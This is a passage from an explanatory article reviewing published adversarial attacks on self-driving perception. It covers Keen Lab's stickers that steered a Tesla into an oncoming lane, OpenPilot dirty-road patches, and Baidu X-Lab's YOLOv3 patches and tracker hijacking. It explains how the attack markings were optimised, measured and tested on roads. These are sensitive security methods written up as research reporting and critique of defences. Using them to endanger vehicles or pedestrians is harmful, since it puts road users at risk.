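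Keen suggested more realistic places for the image, such as a display at the roadside or on the back of the car in front, and pointed out that many taxis in China show advertisements in the rear window. It did not report a test with either, and a display farther from the camera would fill much less of the image. If the fisheye lens spreads its 120 degrees evenly across the image's width, a television 1.2 metres wide, one metre from the camera, would fill about half of that width. A taxi screen one metre wide would fill about 5% at ten metres and about 16% at three metres. The attack is therefore most plausible in a queue at a traffic light, where running the wipers on a dry windshield does the least harm.

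*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a roadside billboard designed to affect a driving model, which made the model steer in a different direction. According to Jing and colleagues, however, this attack needed full knowledge of the model. The result supports Keen's general idea of using roadside displays, but not the claim that Keen's pattern would start a Tesla's wipers from the side of the road.

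Tesla's objection therefore describes the experiment fairly. The Register's *FYI* (2019) also describes a television in front of the camera as hardly a practical attack. Tesla was probably right about safety too, as long as the attack can only start the wipers. They may distract the driver, who can turn them off. An image that kept the wipers still in heavy rain would be more dangerous, but Keen tested only whether an image could start them.

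The reference to the beta version is less convincing, because Tesla had released the function to its customers and a label in the manual does not change how the network responds to an image. With the label, Tesla does warn drivers not to rely on the automatic setting, which reduces the harm a mistake can do. In its modest conclusion, Keen noted that wipers with an ordinary rain sensor did not have this problem and hoped that manufacturers would make functions like Tesla's more stable.

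The Register could not determine whether Tesla had fixed the weakness. In November 2019 the company began releasing a new neural network for detecting rain, trained on more than a million images. According to release notes quoted by Electrek, it would make the wipers more likely to start in light rain and adjust them better when the rain changed. Neither improvement was aimed at deceptive images, and a network that reacts to fainter signs of water might be easier to trick.

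The wipers also worked badly when nobody was attacking them. Levin's *Why Are Tesla's Automatic Wipers Such Garbage?* (2024) reported that owners were fed up with them, and Electrek's *Tesla is updating its notoriously bad auto wipers 'soon'* (2024) found that Tesla was still using cameras without a rain sensor. Keen had begun with one of the car's less reliable functions, so its success there did not mean that the lane-detection network would be as easy to mislead.

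## The lane experiments: stickers that the car took for a lane line

Misjudging the edge of a lane can put a car in front of oncoming traffic, a much greater danger than misjudging rain. Keen Security Lab therefore moved on from the wipers to lane detection in the same 2019 report, using the same Model S and root access. The team found it difficult to hide a real lane line from the car but easy to make it detect a line that wasn't there.

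### From the camera image to a lane

Lane detection was one of many outputs of Autopilot's large neural network. The output was a 640 by 416 grid of numbers, each giving the network's confidence that a lane line ran through that spot. Displayed as a picture, this probability map was dark, with bright streaks where the network detected lines.

To design an attack, the team had to know which part of the camera image each point of the map matched. It found by experiment that the map left out a strip at the top of the image and another at the bottom. Adding 48 empty rows above the map and 16 below gives a grid of 640 by 480, half the width and height of the camera image. When the team doubled the grid to full size, the streaks lay on top of the lines in the photograph.

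Jing and colleagues later worked out which of the three forward-facing cameras the car used to detect lane lines. They parked in front of a clear lane line and covered the cameras in different combinations. The line appeared in the output only when the main camera was uncovered, and covering the other two made no difference.

Further code on the graphics chip turned the probability map into lines the car could steer by. It blurred the edges of the streaks, searched for lines along a virtual grid and described each line by a few control points, much as a drawing program stores a curve. It then filtered out false detections and determined the type of each remaining line. The software put the results into a virtual map of the car's surroundings and also recorded the position of the road's shoulders and a history of the lanes. A controller located the car in this map and decided where to steer.

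Keen did not take the controller apart. Most of its code was driving rules, and it did not interact directly with the cameras. The team reasoned that anyone who could change the detected lanes could change the car's path. This was an assumption until the road test, because the filters or the checks on the virtual map might have discarded a false line.

### Hiding a real line

Keen searched for small changes on and around the lane line, again by sending altered images through the car's computer. The search also had to allow for perspective. Keen ruled out blinding the camera or covering the line because either would obviously make lane recognition fail and reveal nothing about Tesla's algorithm.

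In tests on image files, strong noise added to the left lane line made it vanish from the output, while weaker noise had almost no effect. The team could also make the line vanish by placing patches around it, and these patches were simple enough to build. When the researchers put such patches on a real road, the car's central display showed only the right-hand line.

These patches were the smallest change that worked, and Keen still thought a driver would find them hard to miss. The lab concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and that an attacker would have difficulty disabling it on a moving car with unobtrusive markings. Keen published this failure alongside its successes, which makes its account of the second attack more credible.

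Keen suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many pictures of broken or partly covered lines. That would make sense, because paint wears off and dirt or other cars often hide part of a line. A network that needed a complete line would fail on many ordinary roads.

### Three small squares and an intersection

The team got the idea for the opposite attack from this strength. To detect a lane line worn down to three flecks of white paint, a network has to respond strongly to a row of small bright marks with bare asphalt between them. Three stickers in a row produce almost the same pixels, so the network will tend to detect a line there too. Tesla could make the network stricter, but the network would then miss more worn lines, which drivers meet far more often than an attacker's stickers.

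Keen first added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane line with high confidence. The researchers then stuck small markings on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop and resume on the far side. They turned on Autosteer, the Autopilot function that keeps a car in its lane, and let the car cross.

According to Keen, the car treated the stickers as the continuation of the line on its right. They led it left, towards the line separating the two directions of traffic on the far side. The car should have kept that line on its left, but it treated it as the right-hand edge of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

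None of the filters and checks in Tesla's software prevented this. Keen concluded that the car's driving decision depended only on the lane lines its camera detected. The test supports this for an empty lane, but Keen did not report a test with an approaching car, which might have made Autopilot respond differently. Keen argued that a car for ordinary roads must recognise a lane for oncoming traffic and ignore any line that leads into it.

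The attack was much more practical than a television in front of the windshield, since stickers are cheap and need no power. But Keen's 2019 report did not give the car's speed, the size of the stickers or the number of attempts, so readers could not tell how often the car had followed the stickers.

### Designing a marking by computer

In August 2021, Jing and colleagues published a fuller study of false lane lines at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference on computer security. Five of the eight authors belonged to Keen. They called their work the first investigation of lane detection in a real vehicle, although Keen had described two lane attacks on a Tesla in 2019. The new paper added a systematic way to design the markings and measurements that the earlier report lacked.

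A black-box attacker with a car like the victim's needs markings that the network will detect as a lane line but drivers will overlook. There are far too many possible sizes and positions to try by laying stickers on the road and driving towards them, so Jing and colleagues tried them in image files and tested only the best result on the road.

For this to work, every marking in an image file had to correspond to a sticker that a person could make and place. Jing and colleagues described a marking by eight numbers. Six of them gave its length, width, rotation, distance ahead of the camera, distance to the side and distance from the next marking. The other two were the number of markings and ΔG, the amount by which they brightened the ground on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual geometry of a camera then determined which pixels to change:

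u = Fx · X/Z + cx

v = cy − Fy · Y/Z

Here X, Y and Z give the position of a point relative to the camera, with Z as its distance ahead. The matching pixel is in column u and row v, and the centre of the image is at (cx, cy). The team calibrated the camera to obtain Fx and Fy and corrected the image for lens distortion. Dividing by Z makes distant objects smaller in the image. If Fx were 1,300 pixels, for example, a strip 1 cm wide and 13 metres away would be 1,300 × 0.01 / 13 = 1 pixel wide.

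The search needed a single number to improve. The team divided the visibility of the false line by the visibility of the marking:

S = V(lane) / V(marking)

V(lane) is the sum of the brightness of the lane pixels in the network's output. V(marking) is the sum of ΔG over the pixels that the marking changed. A marking that brightens 50 pixels by 12 each has a visibility of 600. If the lane pixels in the output add up to 300,000, the score is 500. If the marking brightened each pixel by 24 instead and produced the same false line, the score would be 250.

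The team tried five search methods, and the particle swarm from the wiper experiment produced the highest scores. In one comparison, it reached 450 after running the lane detection 87 times. The obvious alternative, starting with a large marking and shrinking or moving it one centimetre at a time, reached only 369 after 1,262 runs because it adjusted one measurement after another and could not find good combinations.

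The best markings were long, thin and very faint. Jing and colleagues repeated the search with camera images from five scenes, in each of which the network had detected no line on the chosen side before they added the marking:

| Ground in the camera image | Width and length of the best marking | Brightening (ΔG, out of 255) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and bright, no other objects in view | 1 cm × 117 cm | 12 | 579 |
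| Clean and dark, no other objects in view | 1 cm × 133 cm | 7 | 563 |
| Clean and dark, with other objects | 3 cm × 72 cm | 12 | 315 |
| Clean and bright, with other objects | 5 cm × 59 cm | 28 | 177 |
| Dirty and bright, with other objects | 1 cm × 83 cm | 25 | 108 |

The network was thus easiest to mislead on clean, empty ground, where a finger-wide strip hardly brighter than the asphalt was enough. Rotating a marking made it less effective, with an average score at 30 degrees about 40% lower than for a straight marking. This makes an attack harder, because an attacker usually wants the false line to point away from the correct course.

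### The drive through the crossroads

The team could not reproduce the exact brightness from the search on a real road, where brightness depends on the light and the material. It used white stickers, which stand out from the ground much more than the faint strips in the image files. The search had scored fainter markings higher, so the team used only the shape and position of its markings in the road tests.

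In the first test, the researchers used either one strip 1.5 metres long or two 40 cm strips with a 70 cm gap between them, all 1 cm wide. They recorded 60 lane images while driving from 15 metres away to 3 metres away. The single strip produced its strongest false line between 12 and 5 metres, and the pair between 7 and 5 metres. Both layouts worked in bright and dark surroundings. At 40 km/h, a car passes through the single strip's strongest range in about 0.6 seconds.

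In the second test, the car drove through a crossroads with Autosteer on and no human intervention, at an average speed of just over 40 km/h. Before the crossroads, the network correctly detected the road's middle line on the car's left. Then it detected the stickers as a lane line and the car began to swerve. As the car moved left, the middle line became the right-hand edge of its detected lane. The car ended up 5.1 metres from its correct course, more than two and a half times its own width, and kept driving in the oncoming lane.

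This is good evidence that a false line can pass through all the later stages of Tesla's software and reach the steering. But Jing and colleagues documented one such drive and gave no success rate for repeated ones. Their scores measure how strongly the network responded to an image, not how often a car would leave its lane.

They also compared their method with an attack by Ben Nassi and colleagues, who had projected images in front of driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's lane detection. According to Jing and colleagues, the projections worked only in the dark and drivers could easily notice them. Stickers work by day and remain on the road after the attacker has left.

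### Whether the driver can take over in time

Tesla responded to the 2019 lane attack in a statement that Keen Security Lab published with its results. The company said the attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be prepared to do so. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, who agreed with Tesla but thought the findings might justify some improvements to the car.

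Tesla respected the work even though it thought the attack posed no real danger. In its statement refusing a bounty, the company acknowledged the "extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill" behind it, as InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports. Elon Musk also commended the lab publicly, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019). Two years later, Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that their stickers could change a car's behaviour in Autosteer. It again stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and it did not mention any plan to fix the weakness.

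Tesla's argument holds only if the car leaves its lane slowly enough for a ready driver to take over. Jing and colleagues claimed that it leaves too quickly. They wrote that at about 40 km/h the car needs only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres off course, while drivers take between 1.20 and 1.35 seconds to react to an unexpected event.

They presented the 0.918 seconds as a consequence of the speed, but the figure is almost certainly too low. To move 5.1 metres sideways from a straight course in that time, a car would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 m/s². That is more than the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres don't grip that well. With a firm but realistic swerve of 3 m/s², the same movement takes about 1.8 seconds. The driver would still have very little time. With a reaction time of 1.35 seconds, they would begin to respond before the movement was over, but the car would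 already be 2.7 metres off course.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence. It included the driver's reaction time in its definition of a successful attack. Sato and colleagues presented it at the same 2021 conference as Keen's paper. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. Because the software is public, they could calculate gradients and run a white-box attack.

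Their attack used a large patch that looks like a road repair with dirt on it. The dirt is a grey pattern designed to bend the lane lines that the network detects. The patch leaves the real lane lines in place, and its pattern is always darker than they are. In the main tests the patch was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, much bigger than Keen's stickers. Two people could lay it in eight smaller pieces, taking 5 to 10 seconds for each. In this form the attack still succeeded in up to 93.8% of cases.

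A patch has to be this size because one misleading camera image has almost no effect. In the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, OpenPilot could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. The steering can therefore turn at most 1.25 degrees before the next camera image arrives, which moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h. The patch has to work in many images in a row. Each small turn also changes the car's view of the patch, so the researchers simulated the car's movement and recalculated the later images while designing the pattern.

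Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which meant moving 73.5 cm sideways on a highway or 28.5 cm on a local road. The time limit came from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds, so they had chosen the figure least favourable to their attack.

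They took 40 short clips from recorded drives and tried to steer the car once to the left and once to the right in each. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of these 80 cases, after about 0.9 seconds on average. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would start correcting the steering well after the car had reached the edge of the lane.

The 2.5 seconds is how long drivers take to brake in a normal car, but here they would have to take back the steering. Sato and colleagues argued that the two are comparable, because a person whose car is steering itself is as passive about the wheel as a normal driver is about the brake. The real delay may be longer. In a simulator study they cite, Autopilot failed 6.2 seconds before a potential crash, and 40% of drivers did not react in time to avoid it. However, a car that touches a lane line has not yet crashed, and if the next lane is empty, the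 driver may still have time to steer back.

A driver might also see the patch and take over before it affects the car. In an online survey, Sato and colleagues showed 100 drivers images of an approaching patch. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the attack took effect. People may judge differently in a moving car than when looking at pictures, but most participants evidently did not see a dirty road repair as a reason to stop using the system.

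Sato and colleagues also drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes next to its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten drives with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its automatic emergency braking never activated. A collision warning sounded in five of the drives, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, too late for a person to react. For safety reasons, and because they had no private test track, the team fed the false lane data into the software instead of laying a patch on the road. They tested a printed patch separately on a 1:12 scale paper road, where OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees they had calculated.

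This evidence weakens Tesla's reply considerably. A driver can always override the system, but if an attack works within one second, even an attentive driver may correct the steering too late. The evidence doesn't show that a Tesla driver would have been unable to stop the swerve in Keen's tests. Sato and colleagues never tried their patch on a Tesla, and even between three versions of OpenPilot's lane detection, the attack carried over in only 63% of cases on average.

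### Roads with real lane lines

Sato and colleagues also criticised Keen's 2019 experiment because the stickers had misled the car on a road without lane lines, while lane-centring systems are designed for roads that have them. To test whether such markings would work on a normal road, they drew a false white line, 10 cm wide, on marked roads in their recorded drives. They tried every combination of start and end points at 20 cm intervals and kept the best one.

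A false line 12 metres long succeeded in only 2.5% of cases, while a dirty patch of the same length succeeded in 66%. At 36 metres, the line succeeded in 54% of cases and the patch in 100%. Keen's markings covered less than 5 metres, so they would probably have little effect next to real lane lines, at least on OpenPilot.

Keen's attack still matters, though the objection limits where it is likely to work. Most roads have intersections, and Tesla's software kept steering through one after the painted lines had ended. An attacker can also choose the location, as Keen did by picking a place where the network had no real line to follow.

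### Defences and later tests

Jing and colleagues suggested several defenses but tested none of them. They proposed that the software reject lines that are much smaller than real ones or that lead into a sharp turn. A size limit looks useful because their strips were only a tenth as wide as a typical lane line, but a strict limit would also discard some badly worn lines and lose part of the robustness that Keen had admired. They also proposed training the network on images with false markings, using GPS and radar to detect that a car is in the wrong lane, and warning the driver when a line looks abnormal.

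Sato and colleagues tested five simple defences against their own patch, all of which alter the camera image before it reaches the network, for instance by compressing it or adding noise. At settings that did not disturb normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases. They thought detailed road maps were a more promising defence, since the car could compare the lines it detects with those on the map. But somebody would have to keep the maps up to date for every road, and Tesla had rejected this approach because it could not be extended to enough roads.

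The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also lists Keen's work as Incident 159, under the title *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. The editors have since downgraded it to an "issue" because it does not meet their current criteria. They had changed their definition of an incident and converted several older entries, so the downgrade is not a judgement on whether the attack worked. It fits an experiment in which nobody was harmed, although the page still contains the standard line that Tesla's system allegedly "harmed Tesla drivers".

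The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction in its monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) covers a March 2025 video in which Autopilot failed to detect obstacles in simulated fog and heavy rain. The OECD classes the video as a "hazard" because the failures could lead to accidents but had not injured anyone. Autopilot could therefore still fail in staged tests six years after Keen's report, but these tests involved obstacles in bad visibility, while Keen had used road markings in ordinary conditions. Both of Keen's lane studies used Tesla software from early 2018, so they don't show whether the same stickers would mislead a Tesla with current software.

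## Baidu X-Lab: attacks on the detection and tracking of objects

Baidu's X-Lab chose a model that anyone could download, so it could calculate gradients without first breaking into a product, as Keen Security Lab had to do to study a Tesla's neural networks. In 2018 X-Lab designed printed images that misled the model about the objects in a camera picture. A year later it concluded that such attacks would hardly affect a self-driving car, because the car tracks each object across many pictures. It then designed a new attack for systems that track objects.

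### A printed patch against YOLOv3

Zhong and colleagues presented the first attack at Black Hat Europe on 6 December 2018. Weilin Xu, who worked on it that summer as an X-Lab intern, had shown an earlier version in August in a talk called *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars* (2018). He gave the talk at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, in a session run by GeekPwn, the contest that Keen's founders started.

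The image classifier in the panda example gives one label to a whole picture, while an object detector such as YOLOv3 draws a box around each object and labels it. YOLOv3 lays three grids over the picture, with 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells, and predicts three boxes per cell, or 10,647 boxes. For each box it calculates 85 numbers. Four give the box's position and size, one gives the confidence that it contains any object, and the other 80 give the confidence for each type of object, such as a car, a person or a stop sign. A final step discards low-confidence boxes and duplicates.

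The team had two goals, which it called object fabrication and object vanishing. The crude way to fabricate an object is to raise the confidence for one type of object across the whole picture. Xu found this easy to program but warned that it might be hard to optimise. The precise way is to also control the position and size of a box, so that the fake object appears where the attacker wants it and at the chosen size. To make stop signs vanish, the attacker has to lower the confidence of every box that would otherwise mark one.

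For both goals, Zhong and colleagues used the gradient to find how each pixel of the patch affected these numbers. They also had to calculate how a change in the patch would change the camera picture, so they wrote a program that resized the patch, tilted it into perspective and pasted it into the scene, using only operations through which a gradient can be calculated.

A patch designed this way may still fail once someone prints it, so the team added terms for the distortions. In outline, the search looked for the patch δ that made this sum as small as possible:

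A(x, T(δ)) + a · NPS(δ) + b · TV(δ)

A measures how far the attack is from its goal when the patch appears in the scene x. T is a random change in the patch's position and perspective. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot produce, TV penalises rough patterns, and a and b are the weights of these two penalties.

NPS stands for "non-printability score". The team took it from work by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues on deceiving face recognition. For each pixel of the patch, the program measures the distance between its colour and every colour the printer can produce, then multiplies these distances together. If the pixel has a printable colour, one of the distances is zero and so is the product. If its colour is far from every printable colour, the product is large. The score for the patch is the sum of these products over all its pixels.

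TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A patch with low TV has broad areas of similar colour. A camera can still record these from a distance, unlike the fine black and white noise that Keen tried on its display.

The random change T accounted for different viewing angles and for a patch hung slightly out of place. In each round of the search, the program moved and tilted the patch differently, so a pattern that worked from only one viewpoint scored badly in the next round. Expectation over transformation, the usual method at the time, averages the result over many views drawn from a chosen distribution. Zhong and colleagues described their combination of random changes and smoothing as a different approach but published no comparison of the two.

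They also gave no success rate. The talk ended with a demonstration, but the slides do not list the distances, angles or number of attempts. The lab's next paper, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), describes these tests in one place as indoor experiments with stickers on stop signs or the backs of cars, and in another as real-world car testing. The talk is therefore a good account of the method but weak evidence of how well it worked.

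*Building Towards Invisible Cloak*, a related 2018 study by Yang, Xiong and colleagues, including Zhong, does report success rates for a sticker tested against YOLO. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases when the sticker was digitally inserted into indoor photographs, and in 72% when a person wore it on an electronic screen. On 318 random pictures from a large public collection, the digital version succeeded in only 45% of cases, so the sticker's success depended heavily on the scene.

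Neither goal was new. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes posters and stickers that made an older version of YOLO miss stop signs in more than 85% of video frames in a laboratory. X-Lab's attack closely resembled this academic work. It used a public model and that model's gradients, and its target was not part of any commercial car.

X-Lab's slides also linked to AdvBox, Baidu's open-source toolkit for generating adversarial examples. Both developers and attackers can use such a toolkit to run known attacks without programming each one from the original paper. Developers can test their own models this way and compare two versions under the same attacks before releasing one.

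### How a car follows an object

Jia and colleagues pointed out that after a self-driving car detects objects in its camera images, it also has to predict where each one is going. It therefore links the boxes around detected objects in successive images into tracks, each of which records an object's position and velocity. The driving software uses these tracks to plan the car's path, so a mistake in one image matters only if it changes a track.

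The paper appeared at ICLR 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Four of its six authors worked at X-Lab and two at the University of California, Irvine.

Most trackers use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from imprecise measurements. For each new image, the filter first predicts where the object should be, then corrects the prediction with the detected box. For the horizontal position alone, the calculation looks like this:

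predicted position: p = x + v

corrected position: x′ = p + K₁ · (z − p)

corrected velocity: v′ = v + K₂ · (z − p)

Here x is the last position, v is the velocity in pixels per image and z is the position of the detected box. K₁ and K₂ determine how strongly the filter reacts to a difference between the box and the prediction. They depend on a setting for how noisy the detector is. The higher this setting, the more the filter relies on its own prediction rather than on each new box.

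Before the correction, the tracker matches detected boxes to tracks. It compares each detected box with each track's predicted box by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The tracker then selects the set of pairs with the highest total score and rejects any pair that overlaps too little.

Detectors sometimes miss an object or report one that isn't there, so trackers use two thresholds. A new track starts only after the detector has found the object in several images in a row, and an old track ends only after a much longer period without a matching box. Jia and colleagues used the values recommended in earlier work, 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds, which at 30 images per second are 6 images to create a track and 60 to delete one.

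An attacker who wants to make the tracker lose a car by hiding it from the detector therefore has to succeed 60 times in a row. If a patch works on 98% of images and the results are independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The best road test that Jia and colleagues cited had a success rate of 72% at 30 km/h, which would reduce the chance to about three in a billion.

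Jia and colleagues put the requirement at 98% or more, which they calculated by dividing 59 by 60. This is a useful rough guide, but real images are not independent, because two taken a thirtieth of a second apart look almost the same. A patch therefore tends to work or fail for several images in a row, which makes an unbroken run of 60 successes more likely than the calculation implies.

The requirement also depends on the 60-image threshold. Jia and colleagues noted that real systems usually use lower values, and tested a setting that deleted a track after only 5 images. With that setting, a patch that works 98% of the time has a 90% chance of erasing the car from five images in a row, and even the 72% patch has a 19% chance.

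The calculation applies only to objects that the car is already tracking. If a patch works from the moment a stop sign comes into view, the attacker only has to prevent six detections in a row. If the patch hides the sign in 72% of images, the chance of six detections in a row is about one in 2,000, so the car might never start tracking the sign. But a distant patch covers too few pixels to work well, and the car may start tracking the sign before the patch takes effect. Attacks on detection alone are therefore more feasible than the 98% figure implies, but they have to work at long range.

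### Giving a track a false velocity

Jia and colleagues attacked the link between the boxes and the track, a method they called tracker hijacking. The patch has to erase the real box and, in the same image, produce a false one of similar shape slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and estimates that the object has started to move in that direction.

Suppose a parked car's box is 100 pixels wide and centred at column 300, and its track has a velocity of zero. K₁ is 0.8, K₂ is 0.4, and the tracker accepts a pair if the overlap score is at least 0.3. The attacker erases the real box and creates a false one of the same size, centred at column 350. The two boxes share 50 pixels of width and together cover 150, so the score is 0.33 and the tracker accepts the false box. The filter moves the track to 300 + 0.8 × 50 = 340 and sets its velocity to 0.4 × 50 = 20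 pixels per image.

For the next image, the filter predicts column 360. Even if the patch now stops working and the detector finds the real car at column 300 again, the predicted box and the real one share only 40 pixels out of 160, a score of 0.25, so the tracker rejects the pair. The old track moves on without a car and reaches column 560 ten images later. It can last for up to 60 images. The real car has no track until the detector has found it six times.

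Jia and colleagues described two uses for this. In the "move-in" attack, the patch is on a car parked at the roadside and shifts that car's track towards the middle of the road, so to the self-driving car it appears to be pulling out. With the recommended thresholds, this false obstacle can last for two seconds, which might cause an emergency stop and a rear-end collision.

In the "move-out" attack, the patch is on the back of the car ahead. That car's track drifts off the road, and the real car is missing from the results for 0.2 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car covers only 2.2 metres in that time, so this attack seems less dangerous unless the following distance is already short or the attacker can repeat it.

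To find a suitable patch, the program went through a recorded drive image by image. It first looked for the false position farthest from the track's prediction that the tracker would still accept. The false box also had to overlap the patch, because a patch affects its immediate surroundings most easily. The program then used gradients to change the patch's pixels until the detector stopped reporting the real box and reported the false one instead. Finally, it ran the tracker on the result to check whether the real car still matched its old track. If it did, the program attacked the next image too.

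The attacker needs a false box only in the first image. Once the track has the wrong velocity, the attacker can erase the real box in the images that follow, because the filter keeps moving the track by itself.

### The test on recorded drives

The team took 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos, and selected 20 by hand. Ten had a parked car that suited the move-in attack, and ten had a moving car ahead that suited the move-out attack. In each clip, they marked a small area on the back of the target car for the patch. They combined YOLOv3 with their own Python version of a common tracker. They counted an attack as successful if, after it stopped, the real car no longer matched any existing track.

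Tracker hijacking needed an average of two to three consecutive attacked images. A single image was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. The move-in attack usually took fewer images. A parked car drifts towards the edge of the picture as the camera passes it, so a push towards the middle of the road reverses its expected movement and quickly separates the track from the car.

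With three attacked images, the success rate was nearly 100%. For comparison, the team repeated its attack from the Black Hat talk, which only erases the car. With the 60-image threshold, that attack succeeded in at most about 25% of cases when it fooled the detector for fewer than 60 images. It succeeded in those cases because the car with the camera sometimes turned while the target was missing, and the tracker then failed to match the target when it reappeared.

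The figure of nearly 100% assumes that the patch has already fooled the detector in all three images. It measures how easily the tracker goes wrong after that, not the overall chance that someone with a printed patch would succeed. The comparison with the older attack is still fair because both start from the same assumption.

A printed patch would also have been harder to make, because a sticker on a real car stays the same, whereas the team changed the pixels in recorded video and could calculate a new pattern for each attacked image. Jia and colleagues left physical tests to future work, but expected the methods for handling colour errors and changing angles to carry over.

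The attack needed the detector's weights, and the search also used a copy of the tracker. This tracker matched boxes by their overlap alone, while some others also compare the objects' appearance. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) lists this reliance on overlap among its objections to the 2019 work, and adds that X-Lab demonstrated the attack only with a single tracked object.

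Jia and colleagues cited Apollo, Baidu's open-source platform for self-driving cars, as a real system that uses the same kind of tracker. They did not report an attack on Apollo.

### Later attacks with a real patch

Five years later, *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a team with members in China and at Irvine, first repeated X-Lab's method on video clips from the same collection, but with Apollo's tracker. The attack succeeded in 24.8% of cases with three of the detectors tested, including YOLOv3, and in 8.3% with a fourth.

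This is far below X-Lab's result, but Ma and colleagues' figure, unlike X-Lab's, includes the cases in which the patch failed to fool the detector. That probably explains much of the gap. They also stood to benefit if the earlier attack did poorly, since they were presenting a better method, although one of them, Qi Alfred Chen, had co-written the 2019 paper.

Ma and colleagues traced the weakness to the patch's two tasks, erasing the real box and creating a false one. X-Lab's program added the scores for the two tasks and tried to improve both together. If it gave little weight to the false box, the detector no longer found the target at all. If it gave a lot, the real box often stayed where it was, or several false ones appeared. Ma and colleagues split the process into two steps. Their program first makes the real box disappear and a false one appear near the right place, and only then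 adjusts the false box's exact position and shape.

They also let the program search for the best place for the patch on the back of the car. In a short test with the same amount of computation for each, patches in the chosen place succeeded in 85% of cases and patches in a random place in 20%. Across four detectors, four trackers and two video collections, the full method succeeded in 98.1% of cases on average. Apollo's tracker was the hardest of the four to hijack, but the attack still succeeded against it in 96.9% of cases.

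Unlike X-Lab, Ma and colleagues printed their patches. They put a 74-centimetre square patch on the back of an ordinary sedan and filmed it inside a parking structure and on its roof, with a camera set up like Apollo's. The attack succeeded in 31 of 40 clips (77.5%), with a rate of 85% in bright light and 70% in the darker interior. The tracker did not make the same mistake without the patch.

The team fed the resulting tracking errors into Apollo in a driving simulator, with the car travelling at 20 and 40 km/h. The move-in attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop in 91.3% of 80 runs, and the move-out attack caused a collision in 71.3% of another 80. The short gap in tracking was therefore more dangerous in the simulator than the distance of 2.2 metres suggests. But the team fed the errors in directly as data instead of placing a patch in front of a camera, and did not drive a real self-driving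 car towards a patch.

Ma and colleagues no longer needed to know the tracker's details, because most trackers require a similar minimum overlap. They still needed the detector's weights, which an attacker would have to copy from a commercial car's computer. They also did not study how noticeable the patch was, and a colourful square of that size on the back of a car is conspicuous.

Ma and colleagues tested five simple defences that alter the image before detection. Strong blurring helped somewhat, but it also made the detector worse at finding ordinary objects.

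### Attacks without a patch

By December 2025, Wang and colleagues had found a way to confuse a tracker without misleading the detector. An attacker on foot moves so that the tracker swaps their identity with another pedestrian's. The detector reports both people correctly, so defences that look for manipulated images miss the attack.

The attack exploits the filter's assumption that objects keep moving at a steady speed. In one version, the attacker hurries toward the target from behind and stops abruptly just before reaching them. The filter predicts that the attacker will keep moving, which puts the predicted position close to the target. Because the tracker chooses the pairs with the best total score, a swap can then score better than the correct pairs. In the other version, the attacker waits ahead of the target and suddenly walks off in the same direction as the target passes.

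Wang and colleagues first simulated an attacker who could calculate the ideal path in real time. They designed these paths against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings they knew, and then tried the same paths on five other trackers. In the real-world tests, a person with no such help performed the two movements by instinct, 40 times in each setting. The table gives the results for pedestrians crossing in front of a stopped car, with the attacker and the target in similar clothes:

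| Tracker | Also compares appearance | Simulated attacker | Real person | Real person, without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% | 37.5% | 16% |
| ByteTrack | No | 45% | 37.5% | 16% |
| OC-SORT | No | 69% | 35% | 10% |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 74% | 30% | 12% |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 78% | 37.5% | 10% |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 77% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters because trackers often confuse two people who cross paths by chance. The real attacker roughly doubled or tripled the rate of confusion for most trackers. In other settings, the rate for real attackers reached 45%. Different clothes reduced the rate for trackers that compare appearance. Almost every attempt by a real person failed against StrongSORT, which adjusts its filter to the detector's confidence.

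After a swap, a car predicts one pedestrian's path from the other's past movements. It might expect someone who is stepping into the road to walk along the pavement. Wang and colleagues recorded their car footage with a camera on the hood of a Toyota Prius and analysed it afterwards, so they showed tracking errors but did not test how a car would respond.

An earlier physical attack, AttrackZone, projects a pattern onto the scene. It works only in dark surroundings and against trackers that follow a single object, whereas self-driving cars have to follow many. AttrackZone and the printed patches confirm X-Lab's main point that the tracker has weaknesses of its own. Success rates are lower with real objects and people than in the digital tests, and they vary widely between trackers.

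### A printed object that lidar missed

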